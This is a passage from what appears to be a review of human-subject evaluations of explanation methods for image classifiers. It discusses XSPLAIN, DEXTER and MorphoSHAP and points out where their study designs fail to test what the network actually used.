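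Some newer studies still rely on such judgements. *XSPLAIN* (2026) presents a prototype method for classifying 3D objects and asks people how confident they are, given each of three explanations, that a classification is correct. High confidence is a good sign only if people are less confident when the classification is wrong. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports a survey comparing ProtoPNet, heatmaps and automatically found concepts. People with experience of explanation methods preferred ProtoPNet more strongly, while those without such experience preferred the concepts. The paper advises against relying on simple satisfaction questionnaires.

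Other recent studies include more objective tasks, but these don't always test what the network used. In *DEXTER* (2025), 100 online workers judged whether synthesised images matched the highlighted part of a photograph in shape, colour or texture. They also read reports on classifiers trained with and without gender bias. This second task is closer to practical use because the researchers knew which classifiers were biased.

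*MorphoSHAP* (2026) uses 150 ImageNet photographs. People first see a heatmap with a masked version of the photograph and try to name the object. They then see the whole photograph with its correct label and choose the clearest of four heatmaps. All the methods reveal the same amount of the image, so none can do better just by showing more. But a heatmap that highlights a wolf would make the wolf easy to name even if the network had recognised it by the snow.
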